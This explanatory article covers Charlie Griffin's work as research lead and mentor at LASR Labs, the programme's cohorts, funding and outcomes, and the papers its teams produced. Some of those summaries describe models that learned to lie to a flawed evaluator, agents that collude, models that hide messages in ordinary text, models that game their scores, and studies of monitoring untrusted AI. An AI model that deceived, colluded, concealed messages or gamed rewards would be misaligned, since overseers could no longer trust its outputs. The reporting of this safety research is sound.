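# Charlie Griffin's work as research lead and mentor at LASR Labs

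## How LASR Labs turns a team of newcomers into authors of a paper

The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science lists Charlie Griffin as a doctoral student. Griffin has worked as research lead at London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, a programme in which people new to AI safety write a research paper together in about three months. A supervisor, several participants and the programme's staff all shape each paper, so judging Griffin's contribution requires knowing how LASR Labs divides the work.

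AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. In 2024, LASR Labs described its aim as reducing the risk of losing control of such systems. It now writes more broadly of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google and PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on the subject. In its call for the winter 2027 round, LASR Labs promised such people "a published result and evidence that you can do research", which employers in the field tend to ask for and newcomers usually lack.

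### One cohort, from application to submission

LASR Labs took applications for its summer 2024 cohort until 24 April. It asked for strong quantitative skills, some experience of machine learning and an ability to explain results clearly. It had no formal entry requirements, but it expected successful applicants to have a background such as a doctorate in progress, a few years in industry or earlier work with language models. Applicants filled in a form, took a technical test and had an interview. LASR Labs planned to settle its supervisors by 24 May and send offers by 31 May, so people applied without knowing who would supervise them or what they would work on.

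The cohort started on 1 July in the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a workspace that several AI safety organisations share. Participants spent the first of the programme's twelve weeks, before running any experiments, learning about and criticising roughly twelve candidate projects with help from staff, and asking how each might reduce a risk from AI if it succeeded. LASR says it does this because "research taste", the sense of which questions deserve months of work, usually takes years to develop. In its newest call, LASR argues that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance, and that the choice of question is often the decision with the most leverage. At the end of the week participants stated their preferences and staff matched them into teams of four. In 2023, according to LASR, every participant got one of their top-rated projects.

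Teams spent the remaining eleven weeks, to 20 September, on research and writing. Staff offered machine learning sessions, pair programming, reading groups, talks by established researchers and career coaching. All of this was optional, but teams had to answer for their progress, which LASR calls accountability.

A team can finish with a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put online themselves, before or without review by referees. A workshop paper is submitted to a small meeting on a narrow topic, usually held alongside a large conference, where referees tend to have lower standards and unfinished work is welcome. A conference paper is submitted to the main programme, and in machine learning it counts for about as much as a journal article does in other sciences. In an announcement about NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences,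 the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2025) also distinguished refereed papers in the main meeting from workshops, which it called "a less formal setting for the exchange of ideas". A preprint is enough to meet LASR's goal, whatever referees later think of the work.

The timetable also limits what a paper can attempt. AI Safety Hub (2023), which ran the programme under its earlier name, summarised one 2023 team's experiments on what language models learn when further training rewards some answers over others. The team used no model larger than GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and was small for the time, and warned that the findings might not apply to more capable models. A NeurIPS workshop accepted the paper.

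### Who supervises and who manages

Under both names, the programme has managed its teams and had a senior researcher supervise each one. The supervisor, who usually has a job elsewhere, directs one team's work on one question. LASR Labs has drawn its supervisors mainly from Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the evaluation group Apollo Research and British universities. Staff recruit the supervisors, choose the participants, run the first week, form the teams and organise the training. Griffin's post as research lead was a staff position.

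Two participants from the 2024 cohort described their experience in testimonials that LASR Labs printed in its next call for applications. One praised a supervisor who was "very hands-on" and made sure the team succeeded. The other thanked "Erin and Charlie" (Erin Robertson, who ran the programme, and Griffin) for "securing exceptional research mentors with well-scoped projects", connecting participants with resources and introducing the main ideas in the first week. LASR chose these remarks for an advertisement, so they are weak evidence of how well anybody did the job, but neither participant had much reason to misreport who did which job.

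Much of the staff's influence therefore comes early. By the time a team plans its first experiment, staff have already decided who takes part, who supervises and which questions are on offer, none of which appears in an author list. The line between staff and supervisors is also not entirely clear in later rounds. The supervisors named in LASR's newest call include Andrew Draganov of Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs LASR Labs.

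Many research fellowships pair one newcomer with one mentor, but LASR uses teams. It argues that three or four people working full-time can reach a level of rigour that one person could not in the same weeks, that team members hold one another to account, and that a paper gives everyone a fixed target, which individual mentorship or open-ended exploration may not. A participant in the 2024 cohort wrote that teamwork had made the research go faster. Another argument, which goes back to the programme's Oxford roots, is that team projects need little of an expert's time. The organisers of a student group there reported in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group* (2022) that their "Labs" projects took about one hour of an expert's time a week, which they thought especially valuable if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. They later added a note that they no longer endorsed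 everything in the post. These arguments are plausible, but neither LASR nor the Oxford organisers support them with a comparison between teams and people working alone. The format also makes it hard for outside readers to tell whose idea was whose, because four participants and a supervisor share one paper.

### From student projects to a £15,000 stipend

The Oxford organisers' post gives a contact address at AI Safety Hub, which links their student projects to the later programme. Griffin had direct experience of the Oxford version. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), on which Griffin is the fifth of six authors, is about how pushing an AI system too hard towards an imperfect measure of success can make it worse at the real task. In a post of the same title, the team said it had produced the work in a programme called OxAI Safety Labs, with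 Joar Skalse as mentor. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2024.

AI Safety Hub ran the summer 2023 round for groups of three to five and could not pay them, citing "funding constraints". The programme took the name LASR Labs in the call for its summer 2024 round, dated 9 April 2024 on Griffin's page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. (The UK government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which launched in November 2024 according to the Alan Turing Institute, is a separate body with the same acronym.) Participants were first paid in the round after summer 2024, which Robertson (2024) advertised that October as a full-time programme with a stipend of £11,000.

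| Round | Dates | Length | Support for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Summer 2023 | 12 weeks, part- or full-time | No pay |
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 20 September | 12 weeks | Travel expenses, weekday lunch and dinner |
| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 9 May | 13 weeks | £11,000, food, office space, travel |
| Summer 2025 | 28 July to 24 October | 13 weeks | £11,000, food, office space, travel |
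| Summer 2026 | 20 July to 16 October | 13 weeks | £11,000, food, office space, travel |
| Winter 2027 | 11 January to 9 April | 13 weeks | £15,000, food, office space, flights |

The thirteenth week, called "week 0", was set aside for the opening assessment of projects, which left twelve full weeks for the paper. The latest stipend is about £5,000 a month, in the same range as the $6,400 a month plus housing that MATS, a larger AI safety research fellowship, offers for the same winter.

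LASR Labs also changed other terms. In 2024 it left participants to arrange their own visas and offered letters of recommendation; it now supports applications under a government exchange scheme. It used to ask for some experience of machine learning, but from the summer 2025 round it asked for "machine learning engineering experience". By the summer 2026 call it was offering guidance on automating research work, which the 2024 programme had not covered.

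Much of the known funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. It recommended £37,359 to AI Safety Hub for a scheme to match students with mentors, following earlier support in September 2022, and later recommended £230,010 to LASR Labs. The larger grant would cover nearly 21 stipends of £11,000 each, before any spending on food, desks or staff.

Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Robertson now works there. Coefficient Giving says Robertson joined its technical AI safety team in May 2026 after founding and co-directing Arcadia Impact, which grew from two employees to more than 20 over three and a half years. All the paper acceptances LASR has published date from 2025 or earlier, before that move.

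### What the published outcomes can support

By November 2023, workshops had accepted papers from three of that year's five groups, and two more papers were under review. LASR later raised the count to four of five. All five papers from summer 2024 got into NeurIPS workshops. LASR reports that the main NeurIPS conference, which is harder to get into, accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers and chose one for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers receive. In its newest call, LASR counts three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference and mentions a best paper award at a 2025 workshop of ICML, the field's other big conference. If those three are the same half, the cohort wrote six papers.

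The move from workshops to the main conference is a real improvement in venue, but its cause is much less clear. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, LASR added a week to the programme and began to pay participants, which probably brought in people who could not afford an unpaid summer. It also recruited supervisors from Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. Any of these changes could have produced better papers, with or without better management by staff.

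LASR says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, repeated the figure on behalf of the programme and named the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and an OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous abilities among the employers. MATS reports about 80% for its own alumni, but it counts people who work in the field now, while LASR's wording would also cover someone who took such a job and has since left.

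The programme's effect on careers is the share of participants who got such work minus the share who would have got it without taking part. LASR has published the first share, 90%, but nobody has observed the second, so the 90% alone doesn't measure the effect. If half of the participants would have found a job in the field anyway, the programme added 40 percentage points; if 85% would have, it added five. There are good reasons to think the second share is substantial. LASR chooses people by a skills test and an interview, and it aims its advertising at those who want to join a technical AI safety team within a year. An experienced engineer with that ambition who can pass the test already has decent prospects. Acceptances have the same problem, and they also depend on a supervisor who may have published at these conferences for years.

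Participants in the 2024 cohort rated their likelihood of recommending LASR Labs at 9.25 out of 10 on average. The net promoter score, which is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or lower, was +75, so at least three-quarters of respondents answered 9 or 10. LASR does not state how many people replied. It is unlikely that many of those who did were unhappy, which is a good sign given that the programme had just asked them to work full-time for twelve weeks without a stipend, but the scores don't measure whether they became better researchers.

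A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show whether the programme made a difference. They went through the same form, test and interview, and wanted the same jobs. If, two years on, far fewer of them were working in AI safety than the participants who had only just got in, LASR would have a strong case that the programme was the reason.

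## What the record shows of Griffin's part in each cohort

Griffin published the results of the 2023 projects, helped to run the summer 2024 cohort and jointly supervised a team in 2025. The evidence for these roles ranges from the date on a forum post to an explicit statement of supervision, and some of it is weaker than it first appears.

### 2023: five projects with other supervisors

On 8 November 2023 Griffin posted a LessWrong summary of AI Safety Hub's five projects from that summer. It names one supervisor for each project and lists the participants, and Griffin is in neither group. The summary uses "we" for the organisation, so Griffin was acting for AI Safety Hub by then. Griffin's role during the summer is less clear. The post also advertised for organisers for 2024, so Griffin could have been on the staff for months or have only just joined.

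Francis Rhys Ward's team asked how to tell whether a language model is deceiving someone, which is difficult because researchers disagree about whether such models have beliefs. The team trained models on ratings from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learned to lie. The team called this deception because, by its definition of belief, the models did not always believe their false answers. Larger models learned to lie from fewer of the evaluator's mistakes and were better at targeting their lies to the cases it got wrong.

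Lewis Hammond's team worked on collusion, where AI agents learn to benefit jointly at the expense of others. The team formally defined collusion and then studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The team proposed three changes to the game, proved that they reduce collusion and supported the proofs with simulated agents.

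Nandi Schoots's team examined Contrast Consistent Search, an existing method for finding out what a language model treats as true. The method trains a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at a given layer while it processes a text, and doesn't require sentences labelled as true or false. The team wanted to know what the classifier picks up, and found another training objective that produces very similar classifiers. This objective looks for a direction along which the two statements in each opposing pair lie far apart, while the midpoints of all the pairs stay close together. But the team could choose one of its settings only with labelled examples, so the new objective loses the original method's main advantage.

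Joar Skalse's team compared 17 formalisms, or ways of writing down a goal, for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score called reward. Most methods for teaching a system what people want assume that a reward at each step can express the goal, but earlier work had found natural tasks for which it can't. The team ordered the formalisms by whether one can express every task that another can. It considered only exact expression, so a formalism low in the order might still approximate a goal well enough in practice.

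Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team, which used no model larger than GPT-2 Large, studied which features a language model relies on after further training with reinforcement learning. The model relied mostly on the features that had been easiest to extract from it beforehand. When the relevant feature was hard to extract and a misleading one was easy, the model needed more evidence before it stopped relying on the misleading one.

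A statement of supervision is good evidence of who directed a project, especially when it comes from the organisers, who arranged the supervision. These five results therefore belong to the named supervisors and their teams. Griffin's post shows that Griffin presented the work in public, which is a much smaller contribution.

Griffin already knew Skalse, the mentor on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. A post about that paper appeared on Griffin's LessWrong page three weeks before the summary. Griffin co-wrote the paper but wasn't its mentor, so being an author of a paper from one of these programmes doesn't show that the person supervised it.

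### Summer 2024: helping to run a cohort

Griffin's list of posts includes the April call for the summer 2024 cohort and the 4 October 2024 call for the spring 2025 cohort. The October call also appeared under Robertson's name, so it was probably a joint post.

The fullest description of Griffin's duties is the testimonial that thanked "Erin and Charlie". The participant who wrote it saw the first week and the help with resources directly, but was less able to judge who had recruited the mentors, because LASR Labs planned to finish recruiting them more than a month before the cohort met.

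The testimonial also describes Robertson and Griffin together, so it doesn't show who did what. Robertson may have done more of the recruitment, since LASR Labs' October call asked anyone interested in supervising to write to Robertson's address, although that shows only who answered the emails. There is a little independent support on scoping, which means cutting a question down to something a team can answer in the time. Another participant called the projects "promising and well-scoped" but didn't name anybody.

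Griffin's research interests don't seem to have determined what the teams studied. On 11 July 2024, in the cohort's second week, a post called *Games for AI Control* appeared on Griffin's LessWrong page. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against the people in charge of them, and LASR named it as an area of interest in both calls. But at least four of the cohort's five papers were about something else. Participants had a choice of projects, so a member of staff could influence the options without determining which ones people picked.

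Griffin is not an author of any of those four papers, but three of them thank Griffin by name. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), about models that learn to game their scores, thanks Robertson and Griffin for guidance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), both about how a language model responds to changes in its activations, also thank Griffin. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in a popular tool for interpreting activations and acknowledges only the programme. The fifth paper on LASR Labs' list, *Hidden in Plain Text*, is about language models that hide messages in ordinary text, and it is unconfirmed whether it credits Griffin.

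| Paper | Last author (probable supervisor) | Credit to Griffin |
|---|---|---|
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Mikita Balesni, Apollo Research | Thanks, with Robertson, "for their guidance" |
| Janiak and colleagues | Stefan Heimersheim, Apollo Research | Thanks, with six other people, "for feedback" |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | Stefan Heimersheim, Apollo Research | Thanks, with Robertson and the rest of the LASR team, "for making this research project possible" |
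| Chanin and colleagues | Joseph Bloom, LASR Labs and Decode Research | None by name; acknowledges the LASR Labs programme |
| *Hidden in Plain Text* | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

None of the four papers identifies its supervisor. The last author is the most likely candidate, because machine learning papers usually list the senior researcher last. The affiliations also fit, since LASR Labs wrote in October of that year that it had drawn supervisors from both Apollo Research and Decode Research.

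Being thanked in a paper shows that someone helped and was not listed as an author, but it is a poor measure of how much they helped. The same four participants (Jett Janiak, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Giorgi Giglemiani and Nora Petrova) worked on both papers with Heimersheim as last author, but they described Griffin's help differently in each. In one paper they thanked Griffin for feedback and only Robertson for "guidance". In the other, which came out in the same month, they thanked Griffin and Robertson together for making the project possible. Griffin may have commented on only one of the drafts, but it is at least as likely that different people wrote the two acknowledgements and nobody compared them.

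Feedback is an especially loose category. Janiak and colleagues thanked seven people for it, including James Wilken-Smith, a participant on the team that wrote *A is for Absorption*, so a helpful conversation in a shared office may have been enough to earn a mention. The paper's second author, Jacek Karwowski, was also the first author of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which Griffin co-wrote, so Griffin might have commented as a former collaborator rather than as LASR staff.

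*Honesty to Subterfuge* uses a stronger word, "guidance". McKee-Reid and colleagues gave Robertson and Griffin "especially" warm thanks for it and separately thanked eight other people for feedback, so they evidently distinguished the two staff members' contribution from commenting on the work. The word alone doesn't show whether Griffin advised on the experiments or mostly kept the project on schedule.

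*A is for Absorption* does not name Griffin, but this is only weak evidence against his involvement, because Chanin and colleagues thanked no individuals, not even Robertson, who was running the programme. They also cite a paper from the 2025 ICLR conference, so they were still revising the text months after the cohort had finished, and an earlier version may have had a longer acknowledgement.

Griffin's three confirmed credits therefore come from two teams. If each of the other papers had its own team, the cohort had four teams, and Griffin has no confirmed personal credit from two of them. Griffin may have helped those two just as much, since authors rarely thank people for work that ended before their own began.

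### When Griffin was research lead

There is no dated public statement of when Griffin became research lead or left the post. LASR's calls for applications don't list staff titles, and Griffin's LessWrong page doesn't list a job title. Griffin's student page at the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science is undated. Griffin may not have held the title throughout their time with the programme.

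Griffin was publishing for AI Safety Hub in November 2023, worked with Robertson on the summer 2024 cohort and was still advertising the next round on 4 October 2024. The call for summer 2025, which closed on 26 April of that year, is not among Griffin's posts. This fits Griffin leaving in the winter of 2024–25, but a colleague may have posted the call instead. LASR's staff was changing in any case, since the October 2024 call also advertised a programme manager job.

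If Griffin left the staff that winter, they would have had little or no part in managing the spring 2025 cohort, whose papers did well at the main NeurIPS conference. They could still have helped recruit its participants and supervisors before leaving, but the dates don't show how far that preparation had got.

### 2025 and 2026: supervising one team

*When can we trust untrusted monitoring?* (a March 2026 post by Gardner-Challis, Morgan S and colleagues) credits Joan Velja and Griffin as supervisors of a LASR team that studied relying on one AI system to watch another. This credit is much more informative than the thanks from 2024, because it shows that Griffin shared responsibility with Velja for directing a particular team's research. It does not show how the two divided the work or which of them, if either, proposed the question.

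Griffin is also the last of the post's six authors. Authors claim to have contributed to a piece of work and share responsibility for it, but an author list usually doesn't show who did what. Some papers add a note about contributions. McKee-Reid and colleagues, for example, marked their four participants as equal contributors, though this doesn't show Balesni's share. For the 2025 project, the authors stated Griffin's role, so readers don't have to guess it from the order of the names.

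The project was part of "LASR Labs 2025", which had two rounds. The summer round is more likely, because the post appeared about four and a half months after it ended and ten months after the spring round ended.

The supervision credit is also the best clue to Griffin's later employer. It names the two supervisors, then lists the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute in a single bracket. Oxford may be Velja's affiliation and the Institute Griffin's, or both may be Griffin's. Either way, Griffin had a connection with the Institute, which was already one of LASR's usual sources of supervisors. The bracket doesn't give a job title or starting date, and an affiliation isn't necessarily employment.

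By then Griffin was working with a team on a subject close to Griffin's own. Since *Games for AI Control*, Griffin had listed posts from March 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 on overseeing AI systems that might be working against their operators. Nothing on the list ties them to LASR. The August post went up during the summer round, but the date alone doesn't show that it was that cohort's work.

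A second post, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026), appeared one day after the LASR paper. It argues that current models would find it hard to resist training meant to reveal what they can do. A comment about the post describes the monitoring paper as "our recent safety case" and points to a gap in it that the new argument addresses. The post is therefore a follow-up to LASR research, but no LASR credit for it is confirmed, and the work could have been done entirely outside the programme.

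Griffin has no confirmed credit from a LASR cohort for 2026. Their listed posts end in April, before the summer round began in July, so they can't show whether Griffin took part. People do return to LASR in new roles. For example, Satvik Golechha was an independent co-author of *A is for Absorption* in 2024 and is listed as a supervisor from the AI Security Institute in LASR's newest call.

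## The 2024 papers on what happens inside language models

Three papers from the summer 2024 cohort examine language models' activations. Stefan Heimersheim's team wrote two of them, and another team wrote *A is for Absorption*. The work matters for safety because researchers hope to catch deception or bias by inspecting a model's internal state. To do that, they need to know which internal differences affect the output and how often their tools miss something.

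### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and in these papers an activation is that total at one token after one layer. An activation has 896 numbers in the smallest model that Janiak and colleagues tested and up to 4,096 in the larger ones. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into a score for every possible next token. The final token is a natural place to intervene because no other position has access to the whole text. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, each position can draw only on earlier ones.

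An activation is also a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a researcher can move it and see how the output changes. Heimersheim had reason to expect that small moves would do little. Many researchers think that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The concepts would then overlap and interfere, so a model that computes with them should need some way to correct small errors. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported early signs of this in July, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, and Heimersheim announced a plan to continue the work with a LASR team over the next three months, so the question came from outside LASR's staff.

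### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues took two prompts and recorded the activation at the last token of each after the model's first layer, labelled A for the first prompt and B for the second. They mixed the two with the formula A + α(B − A), where α runs from 0, which gives A, to 1, which gives B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replacing A with the mixture before the remaining layers ran.

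If F(X) is the activation after the last layer when X has replaced A, the change in output is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The team calculated d(α) at 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided by d(1), so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other was the same except that it ended in "was in". The smallest Qwen2 model's top prediction was "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Because the prompts share all their earlier words, replacing A with B reproduces the model's normal run on the second prompt, so the curve leads from one genuine output to the other. The curve was flat, jumped sharply and went flat again. It would have been a straight line if the output had changed in proportion to the mixture. In the first flat stretch, mixing some "in"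 into "very" hardly changes the output. At the jump, a small further change moves the output most of the way to that of the second prompt. The gap between the model's scores for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar pattern, so the jump also appears in the model's predictions. The team called the flat areas stable regions and the jump a boundary.

They compared this with pairs of similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of", followed by either "mist" or "dust". For these pairs, the curve was close to a straight line. This means that the change was spread fairly evenly along the path, as one would expect if both activations were in the same region. It doesn't show greater sensitivity, because dividing by d(1) scales every curve to the same height, however small the total change.

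The team concluded that the regions seem to follow differences in meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the regions exist. The team wrote only three similar and three dissimilar pairs of texts, and the contrast between them was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. In a wider check on the smallest Qwen2 model, the team measured the steepest slope of each curve (a straight line has a slope of 1 throughout). Pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even if the texts had nothing else in common, and pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. After one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly the current token, so these regions may separate words more than meanings. The curve between "mist" and "dust" is nearly straight even though the words differ, which supports the team's conclusion, but a convincing test would need many more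 pairs like that.

In the main test, the team ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). In both families, the typical jump was sharper in larger models. OLMo's developers also publish copies of their models saved during training, which let the team watch the regions form. Models with random starting weights gave almost straight lines, so the regions come from training rather than the architecture. The jumps sharpened as training went on, and the smaller OLMo model levelled off sooner.

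The size of the regions is less certain. Earlier researchers had divided activation space into polytopes, small cells within which none of the network's internal switches flips. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of flips in the last layer alone on a path that seemed to cross one boundary between stable regions. This suggests that a stable region contains many polytopes, but the evidence is indirect because the team didn't measure a region's volume or count the regions. They also studied only a few fairly small models. They had seen similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Google's open Gemma models, and they didn't explain why.

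A NeurIPS 2024 workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks accepted the work under the title *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*.

### Synthetic activations in GPT-2

The same team's second paper tested a popular tool for interpreting activations, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation a as a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild a from f:

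f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the weights W and b, and σ is typically a function that turns negative values into zero. Researchers call the entries of f latents. Training penalises both poor reconstruction of the activation and the use of many latents at once, so the SAE represents each activation as the sum of a few directions, each with its own strength. Ideally, every latent stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

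Giglemiani and colleagues asked whether such a list fully describes an activation. If an activation is just a "bag" of latents, combining any few latents at plausible strengths should produce a realistic activation. The team built synthetic activations in three ways. The simplest method picked latents at random. The second replaced each active latent in a real activation with one that is active about as often. The third also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

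The team judged the results by moving real activations in GPT-2 small towards each kind of target in 100 steps and recording the step at which the output changed fastest. This step comes earlier when the target is another real activation. The table also gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 0 means a target behaved exactly like a real one.

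| Target | Mean step of fastest change | KS, steps of fixed length | KS, steps as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents matched for frequency and angle | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents picked at random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random point with realistic statistics | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

With steps of fixed length, the carefully built activations come closest to real ones, and the team took this as evidence against the bag-of-latents account. But the targets lie at different distances from the starting point, and a farther target takes more steps to have an effect. When each step instead covers 1% of the distance to the target, activations built from randomly chosen latents do slightly better than either matched version. Much of the apparent benefit of matching therefore comes from differences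 in distance.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The team moved away from the synthetic activations in random directions to see whether these had stable regions of their own. Real activations were the most stable under such changes. The carefully built synthetic ones were about as stable as random points, and those matched only for frequency were the least stable. All of the synthetic activations evidently lacked something that real ones have, although the experiment covered only one layer of one small model. Giglemiani and colleagues presented the paper at another NeurIPS 2024 workshop, on tracing the causes of model behaviour.

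### What later work found about stable regions

Follow-up studies have confirmed the basic effect in newer models and helped explain its cause. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced it through GPT-2 Large and found that each layer flattened the stable regions slightly further and sharpened the boundary between them. The effect disappeared when they held constant the output of the feedforward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), but doing the same to the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference.

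This helps explain why Janiak and colleagues saw a smoother jump when they intervened at the seventh layer, since fewer layers remained to sharpen it. It also complicates their finding about size, because OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, so depth could account for part of the difference. Comparing the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers, would help separate depth from size.

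The Gemma exception now looks less general. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found the effect in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They don't discuss the earlier exception, and they rotated activations instead of mixing them in a straight line, so the change in method could explain the different result.

They also tested the theory that had started the project, that stable regions exist to correct interference between concepts. If so, a model should respond more to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push split between two. They summarised the comparison in an exponent, p, which is 2 if splitting the push makes no difference and higher if single directions have more effect. Random directions gave about 2, and directions for concepts such as gender or wealth typically gave about 2.3. At 2.3, by their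 formula, an evenly split push must be about 5% larger to have the same effect, so the preference for single directions is consistent but small. This result fits the error-correction theory, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that the regions themselves could reflect a more general robustness acquired in training.

Heimersheim is an author of both these studies. The most independent support comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a project led from the company Goodfire, although Heimersheim commented on a draft. In Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found that pairs of real activations lie in separate stable areas with a barrier between them, while pairs of synthetic ones generally share an area. They made the synthetic activations from the statistics of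 real ones, not from SAE latents. These activations resisted small changes but lacked the barriers, which refines the 2024 result.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the regions for steering, which means adding a fixed direction to activations to change a model's behaviour. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, they adjusted the strength for each token so that its activation landed inside the Chinese region. On unfamiliar web text, the model chose a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% with the best fixed strength. This modest gain shows that the regions help to predict what an intervention will do.

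### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found an easily missed fault in SAEs. They used a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter, and tested mainly on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs released by Google DeepMind. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" was active instead.

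The team checked whether the "short" latent had taken over the information about spelling. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, setting it to zero had little effect. They called this feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes in a general feature and the general latent then fails to fire.

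The cause lies in the penalty for using many latents. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so an SAE can save a latent by storing both facts in one. Suppose that a share p of inputs has both features and a share q has only the general one, and let δ measure absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Chanin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified SAE, the average penalty is

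p(2 − δ) + q

and that the SAE rebuilds its input perfectly whatever δ is. In their toy example the general feature appears in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. So p is 0.05 and q is 0.20, and complete absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in accuracy. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards absorption. When the team made the same features appear independently, the SAE recovered each of them correctly.

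The team found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs, which have more latents and so more room for specific ones that can absorb a general one. It was also more common in sparser SAEs, which use fewer latents at a time and so benefit more from absorption. Making an SAE less sparse reduces absorption, but its first-letter latents then fire on more of the wrong words. The measured rates are probably too low, since the team counted only cases in which the general latent didn't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominated. All the measurements on language models concern spelling, but the proof applies to any general and specific pair. A latent that appears to detect deception could have similar gaps, and someone who looked only at the examples where it fires would miss them.

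The paper first appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interpretable AI. At that stage the team had only hypothesised the cause, as *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* acknowledged that October. A later version added the proof and a sixth author, Golechha, and NeurIPS included it in the *Oral 4A Language Model 2* session on 4 December 2025. The cohort Griffin helped to run also produced a main-conference paper, but this took more than a year and substantial further work.

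Absorption has since become a standard test of new SAE designs. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, includes a version of the first-letter task. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists Chanin and Bloom among SAEBench's authors, so its adoption of the task isn't fully independent. But other groups have changed how they build SAEs in response to absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann and colleagues required the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on. The early latents have to cover general concepts without help from the specific ones, which leaves less opportunity for absorption. Google DeepMind's newer public SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, use this kind of training, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

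Researchers disagree about whether the improvement makes SAEs worse at rebuilding activations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs as competitive at this, whereas *C²R* (2026) leaves them out of its list of designs that do it well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, including some pairs of general and specific ones, and no design recovered the features perfectly. Real language models are likely to be harder, because the artificial data follow the assumptions behind SAEs exactly.

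## The 2024 paper on models that learn to game their scores

*Honesty to Subterfuge*, a paper from summer 2024, is about how models behave rather than what happens inside them. McKee-Reid and colleagues asked whether a model trained to be honest would start to cheat after seeing that an honest attempt had earned a low score. Balesni probably supervised the work, and the team thanks Robertson and Griffin for guidance.

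### High scores for the wrong thing

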